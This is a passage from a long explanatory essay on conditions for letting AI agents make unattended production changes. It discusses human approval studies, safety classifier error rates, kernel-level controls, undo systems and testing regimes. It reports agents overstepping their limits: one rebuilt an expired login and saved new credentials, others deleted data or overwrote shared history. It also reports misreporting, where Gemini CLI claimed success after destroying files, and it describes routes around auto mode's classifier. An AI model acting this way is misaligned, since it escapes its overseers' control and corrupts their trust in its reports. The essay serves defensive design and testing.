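These weaknesses must be weighed against the harm of leaving a fault in place. Suppose a service receives 100 requests a second and 20% of them fail. Every minute of delay adds 1,200 failed requests, and a 20-minute wait for an engineer adds 24,000. A needless restart that takes the whole service down for a minute causes 6,000 failures. Google limits how long its AI Alert system may gather context because "any delay in the mitigation is costly", as Papapanagiotou and colleagues write.

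Many outages also have familiar remedies. The incidents Google most wants agents to repair alone are routine, such as local capacity shortages and task failures known to be temporary. An agent may not need a full diagnosis to fix these. Engineers often restart a failing service first and look for the cause once customers can use it again, and SREGym's agents made many successful repairs without knowing the cause.

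A restart can hide a fault as well as relieve it. If the memory leak from this morning's release is still there, the application will run out of memory again, and an agent that restarts it every hour could keep the alert from firing for weeks. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how often an agent may repeat a repair before it has to call someone. When the remedy never varies, a fixed program like Facebook's repair service can apply it without an agent. An agent is more useful when the remedy is simple but the fault is hard to recognise, which is also when its diagnosis matters most.

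AWS describes a compromise for routine incidents. As in the travel-booking example, a coding agent turns the DevOps Agent's repair plan into a pull request, and an engineer reviews it. The coding agent has instructions to edit at most three files, delete nothing and make no change if the plan is unclear. Automated checks cover the number of files, protected files and basic syntax.

AWS says the whole process takes minutes instead of hours, but the automated checks can't verify that the diagnosis was right. A change that raises the wrong service's memory limit would edit one file, have valid syntax and come with a reasonable explanation, and only the engineer could reject it.

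## Does human approval catch the errors?

When a coding agent submits a tidy pull request based on a wrong diagnosis, an engineer has to notice the mistake and reject the change. The cautious policies at Microsoft and Amazon depend on people in the same way. Research on automation has long given reason to doubt that people reliably reject bad requests, and in 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people respond to requests from AI agents.

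### People who supervise machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, observed that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave people the ones they can't automate. Operators also have to take over when the automation fails, which tends to happen when conditions are unusual and the work is hardest. But operators who mostly watch a machine get little practice at doing its job, so they lose the skill they need to take over.

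Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If a company uses the computer because it weighs more information faster than a person can, the person can't repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An engineer who receives a diagnosis that an agent reached after 25 read commands is in much the same position.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how far people trust automated advice in a simulated flying task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than people who had no aid. Some also followed its wrong recommendations when accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise. Researchers call this tendency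 automation bias.

Some engineers see the same problems with agents. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides from the 2026 SREcon conference, Budichenko claims that senior engineers' skills have declined because they rely too much on AI, and that "people rubber-stamp AI suggestions". The slides include no measurements of either problem, so this is a practitioner's opinion. Budichenko still wants people to verify final decisions and high-risk actions, which would catch no errors if they approved everything.

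### What 1,053 testers approved

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. The catch rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, is more useful. It can rarely be measured from ordinary sessions, because nobody has marked the dangerous requests in advance.

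To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

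The human testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, about 5%. If each command had needed approval from both, the number blocked would have risen from 937 to 943.

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention as requests increase, explains part of the result. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even early on they missed about five in six, so asking less often would probably not be enough without changing the requests themselves.

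The experiment has weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own code, and an engineer whose service is at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment, so a high catch rate could come from refusing too many commands.

Figures from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

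By June, 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. A company that believes its engineers approve every command may be overlooking sessions that ran without approval prompts.

### The classifier's mistakes

The classifier makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless action that it blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it lets through. Anthropic measured both on an earlier version:

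| Test data | Number of actions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | False positives | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | False negatives | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | False negatives | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for unattended changes because it comes from real agents trying to solve a user's problem. It is also the least precise, because with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

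In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrites the history of a shared branch, which the user never agreed to. A user who remembers what they meant has an advantage over the classifier here, provided they read the approval request.

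Auto mode as a whole did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 81% of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks. The classifier never checked many risky actions because the agent took them by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check. A high catch rate on clearly dangerous commands may therefore be a poor guide to how safe auto mode is on the ambiguous tasks that engineers meet during an outage.

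Auto mode has nevertheless become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and one popular code editor, on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Its standard rules call for blocking production deployments unless the user has authorised them. Anthropic, which has published the strongest evidence against constant prompts, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

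### Watching instead of approving

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users do this more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

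Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring, and argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that monitoring catches dangerous actions. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

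Monitoring can replace approval only when an action takes effect slowly enough for someone to notice and respond, or when they can undo it afterwards. Someone watching a staged release has hours to stop it, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Other companies keep people involved by giving agents short tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding that most agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Of the 60 practitioners who answered that question, 47% said fewer than five steps. These are self-reports, and some of the systems were pilots. They show how often people step in, but not how many errors they catch.

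The interviews behind the survey describe more selective arrangements. At one company, engineers carry out a reliability agent's recommendations themselves. Two others use a language model to score their agents' answers, then send experts the doubtful ones and a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample can reveal errors that the scoring misses.

### Twice as many pull requests

Code review is in one respect a better test of human approval than permission prompts, because reviewers know the code and can take their time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

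| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers with at least three active months. The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If 11% of the 100 and 32% of the 310 had no human reviewer other than the author, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose from 11 to about 99.

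The number of pull requests that received a written comment rose from about 39 to 65 on the same scale. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the count doesn't measure how many were reflexive.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. Pull request authors also didn't make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they cast doubt on the claim that each human review prevents a serious fault.

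However, it isn't evidence that the remaining reviews work. A merge rate measures how many changes get through the approval process, which the company had changed by relying more on automated review and, later, automatic approval. Reverts include only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. They leave out faults fixed with a new change, outages resolved in other ways, and code that will be hard to maintain. The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays steady. Reverts per developer still rose about 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests as a whole.

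The company may have lost little because its human reviewers had caught few serious defects, because automated review caught the same ones, or because the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. A team could learn more by planting known faults in test changes and counting how many its reviewers find.

Human review is often limited elsewhere too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though they warn that a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI. Agents may not be the only reason for the lack of review. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks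 from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

### Fewer approvals, or none

Google's engineers conclude that, because the volume of code is growing, people should approve designs and policies and leave individual lines to automated checks. One of Anthropic's figures gives this some support. Users who accept 97% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read plans more critically. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and nobody has shown that they notice a dangerous step in a plan more often than a dangerous command.

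Google also disagrees with Bainbridge about skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when the work no longer scales, and want engineers to design safety controls instead. Yet engineers still get the incidents AI Operator can't solve, which are the hard, infrequent cases Bainbridge warned about. In the DynamoDB outage, AWS's engineers had to improvise a recovery, which may be harder for people who have spent years writing policies.

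Defenders of human approval can accept nearly all the evidence on permission prompts and still argue for keeping a reviewer. A developer who sees dozens of harmless commands an hour learns to expect the next one to be harmless, but an on-call engineer who gets two requests a week, each with evidence attached, has more reason to read them. Requests could be rare if they were limited to irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimates make up only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface, though Claude classified the actions without seeing the systems involved.

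A classifier could help by screening requests before they reach a person. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. Someone who reviews them all sees one dangerous action in every 1,000. A classifier with the error rates above, 17% and 0.4%, would flag 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person would then review 483 requests, about one in six of them dangerous. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without review, so the rarest and most damaging operations may need a person's approval whatever the classifier decides.

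No published experiment on production changes has compared infrequent approval requests that include complete information with frequent requests that include little. The defenders' argument is plausible, but its central claim, that people would catch far more than 13.6%, remains untested.

### What the request should show

A bare approval request shows the engineer only a command and buttons to approve or reject it. The engineer has to work out what the command will affect and why the agent proposed it, often just after waking up. Microsoft's engineers argue that the approval should cover the operation together with its target and supporting evidence. Including the predicted effect and a way to reverse it would make the request even easier to judge.

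The table shows a full request for the traffic drain described earlier, in which one of a region's four cells is returning errors.

| Part | What the engineer reads | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Remove one cell from the load balancer | A remedy that doesn't suit the fault |
| Target | Cell 3, in production, serving a quarter of the region's traffic | Confusion between production and staging |
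| Evidence | 20% of requests fail in cell 3 and none elsewhere, as of one minute ago; every required check is complete | Old data, a skipped check, or a fault that all four cells share |
| Predicted effect | The other three cells go from 60% to 80% of capacity | An overload |
| Way back | Return cell 3 to the load balancer | A change that nobody can undo |

In this form, the evidence for Microsoft's mistaken shutdown would have shown three of five checks completed. The request to run the Prisma command that emptied a developer's site would have listed the live database as the target. On its own, each command looked like one the agent had good reason to run.

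The agent shouldn't supply all the information the approver sees. An agent that has misdiagnosed a fault will usually describe its evidence in a way that fits the misdiagnosis, and the engineer may find the explanation convincing. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool output from the classifier's input, partly so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. The classifier performed worse on cases of overreach when this material was left in. A human approver needs more context than the classifier does, but it can come from sources other than the agent. Google's dry run can supply the predicted effect, and the monitoring system can supply the error rates directly.

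Human approval can fail when the agent writes the request. In one of Microsoft's early tests, an agent's temporary GitHub credential expired, so it rebuilt the login procedure from its own source code and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new credentials for reuse. By completing the login, the researcher helped the agent bypass the system that was supposed to control its access.

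*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an alternative to predicting a command's effect. Its test system can roll back a command that an approver blocks, and it returns the reason to the agent. This could work well for changes to files in an isolated workspace, but it wouldn't help with a message that a customer has already read.

### What a reviewer can judge in the time available

Deployments suit human review best, because most changes can wait. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines, which a colleague who knows the code can still read carefully. The limit is the number of changes. A reviewer with two hours a day can read eight changes at 15 minutes each. If agents raise the number to 16, the reviewer must spend half as long on each or leave eight unread.

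During an outage, an engineer can judge a familiar, reversible repair in a few minutes if the request shows its target, current evidence and predicted effect. They can see, for example, that a drain would overload the other cells, or that the proposed repair doesn't match the failing checks. If the agent proposes an unfamiliar series of commands based on an obscure diagnosis, the engineer can check what the commands would affect, but must either mostly trust the diagnosis or investigate it while the outage continues.

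Moving data between tenants is the hardest of the three to judge from the result. A reviewer can't read 39,700 patient records, and a sentence in a support reply doesn't show which customer's data it came from. For a planned transfer, the reviewer can instead check the authorisation, the identifiers and a sample before the other tenant gets access. There is no comparable check for support replies, and a person who approves them one by one adds little protection if the agent could already read both tenants' records.

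## What would have to be in place first

If people catch only some of an agent's mistakes, a company needs other protections, such as short-lived credentials and an emergency stop, before it lets the agent act alone. It also needs to know that these protections work, because a company can promise them without anyone having tried them.

Bilal and colleagues propose writing the conditions down as an operational contract, with one set of terms for each level of autonomy:

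C = (T, R, G, U, B)

T stands for the tools the agent may use, divided into those that read, propose and execute. R is the evidence it must collect before acting, and G is the gates, or checks it can't bypass. U covers rollout, rollback and the audit record, and B limits cost, time and risk. For the traffic drain described earlier, T might let the agent drain one cell and change nothing else. R would require current error rates for all four cells, and G would require spare capacity in the other three. U would return the cell to service if the drain didn't help, and B would allow one drain per incident.

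A reviewer can check a run against these terms from its record, without needing an explanation from the model. The record must contain all the required evidence and show that the run stayed within budget, passed a gate for every action it executed, and followed the terms for rollout, rollback and audit. Microsoft's mistaken shutdown of virtual machines would have failed this check on the evidence requirement alone.

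Bilal and colleagues present the contract as a template and don't claim that any system implements all of it. They also warn that even a sound gate guarantees only the properties its designers modelled. For example, a capacity check can prevent an overload but can't detect that the agent has picked the wrong cell.

### Identity, permissions and limits

All three actions share seven conditions. The first is a separate identity for the agent, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues already require at Google. Without one, an agent inherits the permissions of the engineer whose account it uses. To test the separation, a company can have the agent make a harmless change and check that the log attributes it to the agent. It can then have the agent try an action reserved for people, which should fail. It can also disable the identity while the agent is working, which should remove all of the agent's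 access without affecting anyone else's.

Permissions should expire with the task. A tester can copy a credential that the agent has just used, then try it again on the same server, on another server, and after the task has ended. Every attempt should fail. The tester should also search everything the agent can read for other keys and try those, because an old key in a forgotten file can give the agent access it was not granted for the task, as happened at PocketOS.

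The limits have to be outside the agent's reach. For every design, Microsoft's engineers now ask whether the agent can inspect, change or bypass the machinery that supplies its tools, identity, rules and credentials. A tester can answer this by running hostile code where the agent's code runs, and trying to edit the rules or stop the program that enforces them. The tester should also disconnect that program and confirm that writes fail. If writes still go through when the program is down, the company may lose its protection during an outage.

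Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues have their software attempt a forbidden action. It continues only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in the log. They do this because a control's container may be running before the control is ready. A company could run the same test at the start of every agent session, which would add only one harmless request.

### Every route to the same effect

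A control that blocks one route to a forbidden effect is of little use if the agent has another. Toyoda and colleagues measured this with real products by replaying the same 15 actions each time, without a language model, while a sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened. Seven actions were calls to the agent's tools. The other eight included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and opening network connections directly.

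| Control | The 7 tool calls | The 8 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program's own permission system, plus a gateway | Checked all 7 | Checked none |
| ActPlane, which works in the kernel | Checked none | Checked 7 and blocked one of them |

On these figures, a company that used both controls would check 14 of the 15 actions, all but a network message of a type that ActPlane doesn't cover. The combined figure is an inference, because Toyoda and colleagues tested the two controls separately. They also point out that adding controls above the kernel would give a company more information about the actions it already checks, but wouldn't cover the routes that bypass all such controls.

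"Checked" means only that a control had the chance to evaluate an action. A control with a badly written rule could check all 15 actions and still allow the harmful ones. A company therefore has to test whether the control prevents harm, as well as whether it checks every action. It can choose something the control should prevent, such as deleting a test disk, and attempt it through the command line, the cloud provider's interface, a script, a background job and a second agent. The control passes if the disk still exists after all the attempts, regardless of what the control's log shows.

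### A record, a stop and a person who answers

The kernel sensor can also help test whether a record is complete. Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's log as a claim and compare it with what the sensor observed. A company can do this for a day of an agent's work and investigate every event that appears in only one of the two records. It should also try to alter an old entry using the agent's own permissions and confirm that the attempt fails.

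Microsoft's engineers want a record of six things for every consequential action: the person who requested it, the operation, its target, any data it moved, the evidence for it, and the authority behind it. Even a complete record can be useless if the people who need it can't find these things in it. To test its records, a company can give an engineer who wasn't involved a change from last month and see whether they can find all six.

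A company should test its emergency stop while an agent is in the middle of a change. Suppose an agent is updating a setting on 20 test machines and someone presses the stop after eight. The company should measure how long the agent takes to stop, then check which setting each machine has. Eight now have the new setting and 12 have the old one, which may be worse than having either setting on all of them. The company has to decide in advance whether a stop freezes a change or reverses it. It should also have the agent schedule a harmless job before the test and see whether the job still runs, since scheduled jobs can keep running after the agent has stopped.

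An agent should also stop without being told to. Bilal and colleagues list the triggers: an exhausted budget, missing evidence, a failed gate, observations that keep contradicting each other, a fault it can't diagnose, and any request beyond its authority. Software outside the model should enforce these stops. Bilal and colleagues' procedure is certain to end only if every attempt uses up some of a finite budget, because an agent that kept producing empty plans without using any of the budget could go on forever.

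The last common condition is that a named person answers for the result. When an alarm starts an agent at night, nobody has asked for the repair, so the obvious choice is whoever gave the agent permission to make repairs alone. That person must be able to revoke the permission. The company can test this arrangement by picking a recent unattended action at random and contacting its owner outside working hours. The owner should be able to find out what the agent did, stop the agent and tell the affected customers. The test fails if the listed contact is a shared mailbox or someone who has left the company.

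### What undo can restore

Some agents in the public incidents made recovery harder by misreporting what had happened. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly analyses a case with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then looked in the old folder, found it empty and reported success. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in a place that had never existed.

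Vanlightly argues that whatever misled the agent into causing the damage can also mislead it during the repair, so people or separate systems may have to do the recovery. They can succeed only if the company has prepared for it:

- A journal records each operation before it happens.
- Versioned data keeps the old copy when a new one arrives.
- An append-only log adds corrections as new entries and never overwrites old ones.
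- Read-only backups survive a mistaken command.

With these in place, a company can usually get back a deleted file or an old setting. It still can't recall an email that someone has read. If another program has already acted on wrong data, for example by placing an order, restoring the data doesn't cancel the order. Someone has to do that separately, which may cost money or come too late.

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 business workflows and 36 faults, includes a payment request that ends in an error. The charge may have gone through anyway, so an agent that tries again may charge the customer twice. Tools can prevent this by giving each request a unique number and ignoring repeats. A company can test its own tools by cutting the connection after a write succeeds but before the reply arrives, letting the agent retry,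 and counting how many times the change took effect.

**Repairs that may not make things worse.** Stratus, one of the agents tested in SREGym, has a more formal kind of undo. Its designers, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, set a rule that a repair may not leave a system worse than the agent found it. They measure how bad things are with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

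The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinite. Each attempted repair then has three steps:

1. Stratus records the state of the system and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while none of its other agents may change anything.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise a separate undo agent restores the recorded state.

Every attempt therefore either leaves the system no worse than before or returns it to its starting state, so the severity after any number of attempts can't exceed the initial severity.

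Undo also helped the agent succeed. With GPT-4o, Stratus solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that a failed repair often makes the next one harder.

The guarantee has three limits. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair installs a faulty program, and the severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30 before undo returns it to 15. The rule ignores the values in between, but customers would be affected during that time. The score also leaves out data. If an agent showed one tenant's records to another, the severity would stay the same because no alert would go off and no machine would break. Finally, because the rule keeps any change that does no measurable harm, useless changes can accumulate.

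The proof also assumes that undo is exact and that nobody else is making changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems. Stratus refuses or replaces commands it can't reverse, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk when asked to delete it. But its lock applies only to its own agents, so if an engineer fixed the same setting during an agent's failed attempt, restoring the recorded state could erase the fix.

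**Incident recovery.** *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that checks for damage after each step an agent takes. If it finds any, it directs the agent to contain and repair the damage, then writes a rule to block similar actions in future. In tests on agents that write code, operate in a simulated household or use a web browser, the system detected more than 90% of incidents. Where recovery was possible, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

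The test conditions favoured the system. All the agents used GPT-5 on benchmark tasks, and people judged the outcomes. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detection rules themselves from descriptions of the risks in each benchmark, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would handle unforeseen incidents. They also excluded tasks in which the agent refused or failed to do harm. Rules written by GPT-5 detected between about 85% and 96% of incidents, depending on the type of agent, but some required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file.

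Xiao and colleagues tested 25 types of incident involving code agents and treated 18 as beyond recovery, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. Several of the 18 are ordinary bugs that a programmer could correct, so the proportion treated as unrecoverable means little. The agent recovered from all 122 incidents of the other seven types, such as installing untrusted software.

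The check took about seven seconds on average for code agents and began only after the agent had acted, so the deletion at PocketOS would have finished before the check started. For deletion and disclosure, a company has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts.

### Before an agent may deploy alone

An unattended deployment needs a canary release, automatic rollback and backups that the agent can't delete. A company can test the first two by releasing a version with a deliberate, harmless fault and counting how many requests it serves before the pipeline withdraws it. The test should cover wrong results as well as crashes and delays, because a version that quickly returns the wrong price would pass any check that counts only errors and slow replies.

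Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose a service handles 100 requests a second, a canary receives 5% of them, and a fault affects one request in 100,000. The canary handles 18,000 requests an hour, so the chance of at least one failure in the first hour is about 16%. After 12 hours it is about 88%, but a single failure might not trigger a rollback.

Someone should test the backups by trying to delete them with every credential the agent can reach, then restoring the newest copy to an empty system. The restore shows how long recovery takes and how old the data are. PocketOS learned how old its newest usable backup was only after it had lost all the data added since that backup.

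Without a reviewer, something else has to judge whether these safeguards suit a particular change. Bilal and colleagues suggest a score, which they developed for network changes:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Novelty measures how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and coverage measures how well the tests exercise whatever the change touches. When coverage is low, the recommendation is to give the agent less autonomy. An agent could raise its own coverage score by writing tests that run every line but check almost nothing, which is a reason to have a separate agent or a person write them. People should also keep control of the pipeline, because an agent that can change the error threshold for a rollback can in effect switch the rollback off.

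A change also has to be safe while it is only partly deployed. During a canary release, the old and new versions often work on the same data. A company can run both in staging, have each read what the other has written, and then roll back. This would reveal a new data format that the old version can't read.

### Before an agent may repair alone

For incident repair, a company needs a list that limits which actions the agent may take alone. Each action should be one the company can reverse, such as a traffic drain, or one whose harm ends without further action, as is often true of a restart. A restart can, however, destroy work that a program holds only in memory. Each entry should state how much the agent may change at once, how often it may act, and how to reverse the action. Someone should try every reversal in a test environment before the action goes on the list. The tester should also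 request an action that isn't on the list, or a permitted one at ten times the permitted size, and check that the request is refused.

The evidence has to be current when the repair takes place. A tester can check this by giving the repair tool an error rate from 20 minutes ago and seeing whether the tool requires a newer one. The source of the evidence matters too. Bilal and colleagues separate authoritative sources, such as a verified configuration, from advisory ones, such as manuals and old tickets, and untrusted ones, such as chat logs. By this standard, an agent could use its memory of an earlier incident to decide what to check, but not as a substitute for checking.

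They also offer a remedy for agents that settle on the first plausible fault. Before a change with a large blast radius, the agent should keep several explanations open and run at least one test that could disprove the one it favours. For example, if it believes one cell is faulty, it should check the other three for the same errors.

When a check is missing, the repair must not go ahead. To test this, the tester should recreate Microsoft's accident by switching off the logging service after the third of five checks. The tester should run the test many times, switching the service off at different points and making some checks return contradictory results. The agent passes only if it hands over to a person every time. One success shows very little, because an agent may act differently on the next run.

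### Before an agent may start a transfer between tenants

A transfer between tenants needs authority from both of them. The sending tenant is responsible for the records, and the receiving tenant takes on duties for data it may not want or have a right to hold. Microsoft's roles limit what each user of a shared agent can make it do, which is a different problem from getting consent from two organisations. Either tenant may withdraw its authorisation, so the transfer program should check both when it runs. To test this, the company can withdraw one authorisation just before a transfer starts and confirm that the program copies nothing.

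The destination and the fields must be fixed before the agent starts to move data between tenants. A tester with the agent's permissions can try to change the destination, add a field or remove a name from the list of exclusions. The program should refuse each change. The test should use invented data, because a failed test with real data would disclose that data.

Isolation between tenants must not depend on the model, so the best way to test it is without the model. A tester uses the credentials the agent would hold while working for tenant A to request tenant B's records through every tool. Each request should fail, however the tester words it. If one succeeds, the company is relying on the model not to make it.

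The company can also put a few invented records with distinctive names in B's data, then search A's replies, logs and agent memory for those names. Any match proves a leak, though a search with no matches shows only that the routes in use that day didn't leak. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes a connector, because a release can introduce a bug like Asana's.

### How many successful trials are enough?

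Even with every safeguard in place, an agent will sometimes make a wrong repair. How rare these have to be depends on what they cost. In an invented example, each correct repair by an agent acting alone saves a company $10,000, because the outage ends before an engineer could have responded. Each wrong repair costs $2 million. If S is the saving, L the loss and p the share of repairs that are wrong, the company breaks even when

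(1 − p) × S = p × L, so p = S / (S + L)

With these figures, p is 10,000 / 2,010,000, or about 0.5%, so an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would lose the company money.

The company then has to show that its agent does better than 0.5%. An agent with error rate p gets through n independent trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, an agent at the break-even rate should have no more than a 5% chance of passing, which gives

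n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This comes to about 601 trials without an error, or about 950 if the test allows one. If the company has five suitable incidents a week, 601 trials would take more than two years.

If the company limits what the agent can do so that a wrong repair costs at most $100,000, the break-even rate rises to 10,000 / 110,000, or about 9.1%, and 32 trials without error are enough. At five incidents a week, that takes less than seven weeks. A company can therefore often make more progress by limiting the damage than by trying to prove that its agent is extremely reliable.

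The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** If the company replays 30 incidents 20 times each, it has 600 runs but may have learned little more than 30 separate incidents would have taught it.
- **The trials are representative.** An agent that has proved itself on quiet weekdays may do worse at a daily peak or on an unfamiliar kind of fault.
- **The agent stays the same.** A new model, prompt or tool can change how it behaves, and so can a new entry in its memory. A company would probably replace the model several times during a two-year test and have to start again each time.

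The formula also compares the agent with an engineer who never makes a mistake. If engineers sometimes make the same wrong repair, the agent's disadvantage is smaller than the formula suggests.

A company can be ruined by a single loss even when the average looks good. An average loss of $2 million per wrong repair could mean that nine in ten cost $100,000 each and the other costs $19.1 million. The break-even error rate is the same as if every error cost $2 million, but the company might not survive the $19.1 million loss. Even if every error did cost $2 million, one could ruin the company before it had saved enough to cover the loss. An agent that gets one repair in 1,000 wrong is well below the break-even rate. But a company without reserves would need 200 correct repairs to save $2 million, and the chance of an error within those 200 is about 18%.

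A formula that weighs savings against harm doesn't work for disclosure between tenants, because the company gets the savings while the harm falls on the customer whose records another customer has read. Answering thousands of support tickets quickly doesn't compensate a patient whose diagnosis has reached the wrong clinic. So no number of successful trials can replace permissions that prevent the agent from accessing the records.

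### Which published systems meet these conditions?

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, lists practices for agent applications that include checking an agent's actions against the live system and making them reversible. It finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments rather than live services. The table shows what each action needs in addition to the seven common conditions.

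| Action | Further conditions | Does a published system meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended deployment | Canary release, automatic rollback, and backups the agent can't delete | None known. Amazon's pipeline has the first two, but a colleague reviews every change before release. |
| Incident repair with write access | A closed list of reversible actions, fresh evidence, and a halt when a check is missing | In part. Google's agent repairs minor incidents alone under many of these controls, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no error rate. Chen and colleagues tested undo only on benchmarks. |
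| Moving data between tenants | Authority from both tenants, a fixed destination and fields, and isolation that doesn't depend on the model | None known. AWS's clinic example isolates patient records without relying on the model, but it has no procedure for an authorised transfer. |
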